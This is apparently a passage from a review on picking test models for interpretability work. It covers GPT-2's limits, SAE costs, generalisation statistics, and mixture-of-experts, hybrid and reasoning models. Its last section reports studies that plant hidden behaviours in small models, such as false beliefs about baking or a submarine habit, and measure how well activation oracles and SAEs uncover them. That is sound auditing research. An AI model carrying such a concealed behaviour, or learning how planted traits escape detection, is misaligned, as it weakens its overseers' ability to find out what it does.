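| Qwen2.5-1.5B | multi-head | 12 | 2 | 63.3% |
| Gemma-1-2B | multi-head | 8 | 1 | 43.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | grouped-query | 8 | 4 | 20.0% |

The two mislabelled models in the table share keys and values among more heads than Gemma-2-2B does, so the results don't show that sharing makes single heads less important. They show only that the most important head mattered more in some models than in others. Even this is based on only 30 problems, so 20 percent is six answers and 43.3 percent is 13. Attention type may still affect which findings carry over, but this experiment provides no evidence that it does.

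### The gap between these models and GPT-2

Neither Armstrong and colleagues nor Usama and Chang included GPT-2 or any model below 1 billion parameters. GPT-2 small is about a tenth the size of the smallest model in either study. Directions may transfer less well to or from it, because Agarwal found that carried directions worked less well in small models, and correctness directions from the smallest source models transferred poorly on ARC. But refusal directions transferred well both to and from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

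A test with GPT-2 would take little compute. Armstrong and colleagues used only the activation at the end of each prompt, so a researcher could fit a map despite GPT-2's different tokenizer. A sentiment probe would be a natural first tool to try. Refusal would be a poor choice because GPT-2 was never trained to refuse requests.

Even a good result would apply only to single directions. Armstrong and colleagues did not try to carry over SAE features or circuits, which make up much of what researchers know about GPT-2. Sadeghi and Becker note that *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* carried over SAEs, but only between models of different sizes in the same family. A map between two residual streams also doesn't show which attention heads in the second model perform the same functions as those in the first.

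## How to choose a test model

The right test model depends on which models researchers want to draw conclusions about. GPT-2 small is still a good choice for learning and for checking a new method against known results. For conclusions about current models, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 are better starting points because they have newer components and published sparse autoencoders (SAEs). But no single model can show that a finding holds widely. Mixture-of-experts, hybrid and reasoning models need their own tests because GPT-2 has no experts, recurrent layers or long written reasoning.

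### The case for GPT-2

The simplest argument for GPT-2 small, that it takes little compute to run, applies to small models in general. The smallest Gemma 3 model has 270 million parameters, only about twice as many as GPT-2 small, and Gemma Scope 2 includes SAEs for it.

GPT-2 small also used to have the best tools. *Model Selection Guide*, an undated online guide, still recommends it for SAE research because so many trained SAEs exist for it. That advice is out of date because researchers can now download SAEs for every layer of several Gemma, Llama and Qwen models.

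A better reason to use GPT-2 small is that researchers have already mapped several of its circuits, so they can compare a new method's output with those circuits. Current models have few such reference circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) uses GPT-2 small for three of its tasks: choosing the indirect object, naming a later year and completing an acronym.

The reference circuit may be incomplete, though. The same paper tests the indirect object task with the two names always in the same order, and Franco and colleagues found that GPT-2 small's circuit depends on which name comes first. A method could match the reference circuit and still miss what the model does with the other order. To avoid this problem, the paper also uses small transformers that researchers compiled from known programs, so the correct mechanism is known.

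GPT-2 small is still the usual model for teaching. In a typical exercise, a student averages its activations separately over 32 happy and 32 sad prompts, uses the difference between the two averages as a steering direction, and checks whether adding it to the activations makes the model's text happier. Students who work only on GPT-2 won't encounter chat formatting, gated neurons or attention heads that share keys, so they should repeat some exercises on a newer model. By September 2025, Qwen3 was a common recommendation for research projects. It comes in many sizes, most of which don't use mixture-of-experts layers, and can answer with or without written reasoning.

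*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), a paper about language learning, compares GPT-2 small to a laboratory mouse and argues that well-tested results on it transfer easily to most language models. The interpretability evidence is much more mixed. Many models have induction heads like GPT-2's, but Llama has nothing like GPT-2's position vectors. The comparison with mice also suggests caution, because vaccines that work in mice still have to be tested in people before they are approved.

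### The case against GPT-2

GPT-2 can't do most of the tasks people now want to explain. If a model can't solve multi-step mathematics problems, for example, researchers can't use it to study how models solve them. *Model Selection Guide* suggests switching to a larger model when accuracy on the task is below 80 percent.

But many questions don't need a capable model. GPT-2 small, for example, almost always prefers the right name in indirect object sentences. A weaker model can even be more useful. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* argues that a powerful model might learn an unnatural language by memorising it, which would hide the preference for natural languages that the experiment looks for.

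The age of GPT-2's components matters a great deal for claims about position vectors or single neurons. It probably matters less for SAE features, many of which matched even between Pythia and Mamba.

The lack of chat and reasoning training is a harder objection to answer, because researchers can't study refusal in a model that never learned to refuse. For other questions, a base model may be good enough, since later training often leaves existing mechanisms in place. Instruction tuning, for example, left most massive activations unchanged.

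Researchers may also keep using old models out of habit. The best available count of which models they study comes from *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), which reviewed 337 papers published up to July 2025. It covers only research on grammar and includes studies that examine only a model's output. BERT, a 2018 model that processes text in both directions, accounted for 30 percent of the results, and BERT, GPT-2 and two close variants of BERT together accounted for 62 percent. Only 13 percent of the studies compared models that process text in both directions with models that process it left to right, as GPT-2 and Llama do.

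### What a larger model costs

An SAE with $m$ features for a residual stream of width $d$ has an encoder and a decoder with $dm$ weights each, or about $2dm$ in total. The table compares a typical SAE for GPT-2 small with one for Llama-3.1-8B. The last two rows use the usual rules of thumb of about two operations per parameter to run a model on one token and six per weight to train on one.

| | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.1-8B |
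|---|---|---|
| Width of residual stream | 768 | 4,096 |
| SAE features | 16,384 | 32,768 |
| SAE weights | about 25 million | about 268 million |
| Storage for a billion activation vectors, at 16 bits per number | 1.5 terabytes | 8.2 terabytes |
| Operations per token to run the language model | 0.25 billion | 16 billion |
| Operations per token to train the SAE | 0.15 billion | 1.6 billion |

Altogether, the Llama SAE needs about 44 times as much computation. Running Llama accounts for about 90 percent of that, so training several SAEs on the same activations saves a lot of money. A researcher can also save computation by stopping the language model at the layer under study. Training the SAE on activations as the model produces them avoids storing them, but each new SAE then requires another run of the language model.

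SAEs of this size for all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B would have 8.6 billion weights, more than the model itself. Few academic groups could train such a set for every model they want to test, which makes the published suites valuable. Using a published suite takes much less computing power. At 16 bits per weight, the model takes up 16 gigabytes, and an experiment on a few hundred prompts needs only one good graphics card.

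### How little one model proves

Trott describes interpretability as a sampling problem: researchers study a few models and want to draw conclusions about a larger population, but rarely say what the population is. A simple calculation shows how much a sample can prove. Suppose a finding holds in a share $p$ of all model families, and a researcher tests $k$ families chosen at random. The finding will hold in all $k$ with probability $p^k$. The 95 percent lower bound is the value of $p$ for which this probability is only 5 percent:

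$$p^k=0.05,\qquad p=0.05^{1/k}$$

| Families tested, with the finding in all of them | Lower bound on its prevalence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 59 | 95% |

A finding confirmed only in GPT-2 could still be absent from 19 out of 20 model families. If it holds in all ten families tested, we can say with 95 percent confidence that it holds in at least 74 percent of families. If it holds in only nine of the ten, that figure falls to 61 percent.

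Model families are not independent samples. Many developers have adopted Llama's main components and train on overlapping sets of web pages. Some also train on text from other developers' models. DeepSeek's versions of Qwen and Llama, for example, add little to a sample that already includes those families. If ten related families provide only as much evidence as three independent ones, the bound falls from 74 percent to 37.

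Researchers also choose models for convenience, and they can't choose models whose weights are secret. The calculation therefore gives no guarantee about the closed models that many people use.

Evidence that a finding generalizes can come from more than the number of models tested. For example, we have good reason to expect induction heads even in models that nobody has checked. A counterexample in a single model is also enough to refute a claim about all language models. Similarly, if a method gives misleading results on GPT-2, researchers should not trust it on Llama without further checks.

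### A procedure, with an example

These steps help to find out how far a result from one model extends:

1. Name the models the claim is about.
2. Check that the test model shows the behaviour.
3. List the components on which the finding depends.
4. Repeat the experiment across seeds, then sizes, then model families.
5. Where possible, change one component and keep everything else the same.

Each comparison in step 4 changes more about the model than the one before. If a finding disappears when GPT-2 is trained with a second random seed, the researcher can stop before testing larger models.

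In a hypothetical example, a researcher finds an SAE feature in layer 8 of GPT-2 small that is active inside quoted speech. Removing it makes a closing quotation mark less likely. The researcher wants to know whether the finding holds in base models that have up to 10 billion parameters and were trained mainly on English text.

To check whether a model closes quotations, the researcher measures how likely it is to produce a closing quotation mark with and without an opening mark in the text. If the probability is the same in both cases, the model can't be used to test the finding. Some tokenizers have a single token for a full stop followed by a quotation mark, so the researcher should add up the probabilities of all tokens that contain a closing mark.

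The finding requires a residual stream and some way to carry information forward from the opening quotation mark, which all the candidate models have. It may not require GPT-2's position vectors. But the feature might only track distance from the opening mark, so the test quotations should vary in length. An SAE trained on 128-token texts may also fail on longer ones.

The next step is to replicate the result, first with a second SAE for the same layer and then on Stanford's five GPT-2 small models, which were trained from different seeds. As He et al. note, all five divide the attention scores in each layer by the layer's number, which OpenAI's GPT-2 does not do. Comparing the Stanford models with one another therefore isolates the effect of the seed better than comparing them with OpenAI's model.

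In the larger GPT-2 models, the researcher could examine the layer two thirds of the way through the network, around layer 16 of 24 or layer 32 of 48, and the layers next to it. They would then move on to Pythia, OLMo, Gemma, Qwen and Llama.

The rule for picking the feature has to stay the same throughout. With tens of thousands of features to search, something will always look like a match. One safeguard is to choose the feature on half of the texts, measure the effect of removing it on the other half, and compare this with removing other features that are active equally often. The conclusion then depends on where the finding first fails:

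| First failure | What the researcher can still claim |
|---|---|
| A second SAE for the same model | One SAE contains this feature |
| Another seed of GPT-2 small | One trained model has it |
| A larger GPT-2 | GPT-2 small tends to have it |
| Another family | GPT-2 models have it, and something about the other family prevents it or hides it |
| No failure | The tested families have it |

It also helps to repeat the original experiment on its original model before moving to a new one, because otherwise a mistake in the code could look like a difference between models. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) first reruns an earlier study on the models that study used, GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B, and then applies the same code to Llama-3.1-8B.

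Suppose the quotation feature appears in every model tested except Gemma. Gemma's local attention layers are one possible cause. The researcher can test this without training a model, by comparing quotations shorter and longer than the local window. If the feature is missing for both, the window isn't the explanation. To test gated feed-forward layers, a university group could afford to train two models at GPT-2 small's size that differ only in whether those layers are gated. To test normalisation, the researcher can use the existing GPT-2 models without LayerNorm and their matched controls.

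### Current models by purpose

| Purpose | Model | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises and checks against known circuits | GPT-2 small | many earlier results | old design and weak abilities |
| Effects of seed, size and stage of training | Pythia | nine seeds at each of four sizes, and 154 checkpoints per model | base models only, with ungated layers |
| Effects of training data | OLMo 2 | public data and training code | fewer ready-made SAEs |
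| SAE features | Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 | SAEs for every layer of several models | private training data |
| Written reasoning | Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 distillations | small enough for most laboratories | very long outputs |
| Experts | Qwen3-30B-A3B | published SAEs | all 30 billion parameters must fit in memory |
| Recurrent layers | Qwen3.5 | sizes from 0.8 billion parameters | no attention weights in most layers |

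Pythia and OLMo both have training checkpoints, although *Model Selection Guide* says that only Pythia does. OLMo is closer to current models in design than Pythia is, and researchers can rerun parts of its training with altered data.

A published suite of SAEs can include both base and instruction-tuned models from the same family. *Qwen-Scope* uses the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3.5-27B but base versions of the other six models. Comparing Qwen3.5-27B with a smaller Qwen3.5 model would therefore mix the effect of size with that of instruction tuning.

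An older model is sometimes a better choice than the newest one. For questions about attention heads, Qwen3 is easier to compare with GPT-2 than Qwen3.5 is, because Qwen3 and GPT-2 have attention in every layer and Qwen3.5 does not.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, has 128 feed-forward blocks (the experts) in each layer, and a router picks eight of them for each token. Researchers can therefore ask which expert produced an SAE feature, a question that doesn't apply to GPT-2.

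Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, answered it exactly. The layer's output is a weighted sum, in which expert $j$ adds its output $u_j$ multiplied by the router's weight $g_j$. An SAE trained on that output computes an active feature's value from its encoder direction $w$ and a bias $b$:

$$f=w\cdot\sum_j g_j u_j+b=\sum_j g_j\,(w\cdot u_j)+b$$

Each expert's contribution is its own term in the sum. Suppose one expert has a router weight of 0.2 and $w\cdot u=10$, and another has a router weight of 0.4 and $w\cdot u=1$. They contribute 2 and 0.4, so the first expert supplies 83 percent of their total despite its smaller router weight. Counting how often the router picks each expert, as earlier studies did, would not show this difference.

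In layer 30, the largest contributor to an active feature supplied 51 percent of the positive contributions on average, while the largest router weight averaged 23 percent. Zhuo and colleagues defined an expert as dominant for a feature if it supplied at least a fifth of the feature's activation on average. In each of the three layers they studied, between 57 and 62 percent of features had exactly one dominant expert. Some experts had recognisable specialities, such as Java or front-end web code.

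Two choices may make the experts look more specialised than they are. The threshold for dominance was a fifth, which is fairly low. Each SAE also had about a million features, 512 times the width of the residual stream, and such narrow features may be more likely to come from one expert.

Neurons inside experts also seem easier to interpret. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) used probes instead of SAEs to test how well a few neurons could identify each of 58 concepts in 12 models. Single neurons did better in mixture-of-experts models than in ordinary ones, especially when the router used a smaller share of the experts. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, did better than an ordinary OLMo model that uses 7 billion. The router may explain part of the advantage, because the probes for each expert used only tokens that the router had sent there.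 Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that this acts as a coarse filter.

### Hybrid models

Several recent models, including Qwen3.5, Jamba, Nemotron-H and Kimi Linear, combine attention layers with recurrent layers. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes the internal activations of these hybrids as poorly understood.

SAEs trained on the residual stream work in Qwen3.5, but they can't replace what a recurrent layer writes to its memory. That memory is a matrix, and each token adds another matrix to it, the product of a key $k$ and a value $v$. For example, with $k=(1,2)$ and $v=(3,4)$, the token writes

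$$kv^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}3&4\\6&8\end{pmatrix}$$

An ordinary SAE feature is a single vector, so it can't match the shape of the model's writes, which are products of two vectors. In *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) trained an SAE whose features are also products of two vectors. At 4,851 positions in Qwen3.5-0.8B, Young replaced one write with the most active feature. At 92 percent of these positions, the replacement disturbed the model's predictions less than deleting the write did. The figure was 88 percent in Mamba-2, a fully recurrent model.

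Doing better than deletion is a modest achievement, and the method has not scaled well so far. In Qwen3.5-4B, the replacement test was at chance. Of the 2,048 features in the SAE that Young studied most closely, only 316 were active on held-out text. Fewer than 1 percent of individual features recurred when Young changed the seed, a far lower rate than for residual-stream SAEs, though the tests differ.

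Circuits in hybrid models can also span both recurrent and attention layers. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that when these models look up information from earlier in the text, the recurrent layers help build the query and the attention layers carry out the search. In larger models, more blocks help build the query. A researcher who examined only the attention heads, as in GPT-2, would find which earlier positions they attend to but miss much of the computation that selects those positions.

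### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Researchers usually apply activation patching to one prediction, but a reasoning model's answer may depend on thousands of tokens sampled one after another. Altering one early token can change the rest of the text.

*Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes two SAEs for DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter R1. They contain features for behaviour such as backtracking, when the model abandons one approach and tries another. Goodfire found that steering failed if it began with the first token of the model's reasoning, but worked if it began after an opening phrase such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about". Tokens near the end of that phrase also had unusually large activations, like those on GPT-2's first token. These are early observations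 on one model, and Goodfire had not yet studied their causes systematically.

Researchers disagree about whether features linked to the vocabulary of reasoning represent reasoning or only the words that go with it. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025) looked for such features in R1-type models and reported that strengthening them improved performance.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested this kind of interpretation on Gemma 3, a Llama model distilled from R1, and other models. For each combination of model, layer and dataset, they picked the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary text, then inserted a few of the words that most strongly activate each feature into ordinary text. This noticeably activated 45 to 90 percent of the features, depending on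 the combination.

A language model then tested 248 of the remaining features more closely. It looked for ordinary text that activated each feature, and rewrote passages of reasoning so that the feature no longer activated. None passed. The test is demanding because the language model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and the result would be more convincing with a control showing that a sound feature can pass.

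Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why SAEs might capture words more readily than reasoning. An SAE with an L1 penalty drops any component smaller than $\lambda/2$, so with $\lambda=1$ the threshold is 0.5. Suppose the word "wait" adds a component of 1 in a single direction, and the reasoning adds a vector of length 3 spread evenly over 100 directions, with 0.3 in each. The SAE keeps the word and drops all of the reasoning, although the reasoning made up most of the vector. Real reasoning may not be spread so evenly, so the example shows only how this could happen.

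*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) compared a Qwen mathematics model with its R1 distillation, using a relative of the SAE that learns how the feed-forward layers changed. About 5,600 features, or 2.4 percent of the total, accounted for hesitation words. Removing them shortened the answers, often without reducing accuracy. This result shows that SAE-type tools can find what makes a model sound hesitant, but it is weaker evidence that they have found how the model solves problems.

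### Models with a planted behaviour

To test whether a tool can uncover a hidden behaviour, researchers often train a model to have one. Such models, called model organisms, give researchers a known answer to check the tool against, but the training method can change how easy that answer is to find.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 model organisms from OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, each trained to have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

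The tools still gave very different results. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, identified the quirk 41 percent of the time on average. Its average fell to 16 percent on new models that the team trained on the quirky models' answers. SAEs gave so little usable signal that Szablewski and colleagues left them out of the main results.

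The most realistic method was also among the hardest for the tools. The team mixed the quirk into the data for one of OLMo's original training stages instead of adding it at the end, which was possible because those data are public. By contrast, changing the order of the training data made little difference, at least for the cake quirk. Repeating an experiment with several seeds therefore isn't enough, because every seed uses the same training method. The ranking of methods also sometimes differed between OLMo and Gemma.

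Training can also damage a model in ways that affect the test. Wang, Bau and Wallace (*How to train your model organism*, 2026) re-examined 19 of the OLMo models with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to a middle layer's output to see which tokens that output favours. The lens revealed more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). In another published set, based on Gemma 2 2B, the models' chat quality score had fallen to 86 percent of the original's.

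A planted behaviour can thus be unrealistically easy to find, or harder to find because training damaged the model. Wang and colleagues recommend learning from pairs of better and worse answers instead of copying examples, and then blending the trained weights with the original ones:

$$W=(1-q)\,W_{\text{original}}+q\,W_{\text{trained}}$$

A smaller $q$ keeps the model closer to the original but weakens the planted behaviour. Researchers who use such a model should therefore report both its general abilities and how often it shows the behaviour. They should also test their tool on versions made by several training methods.
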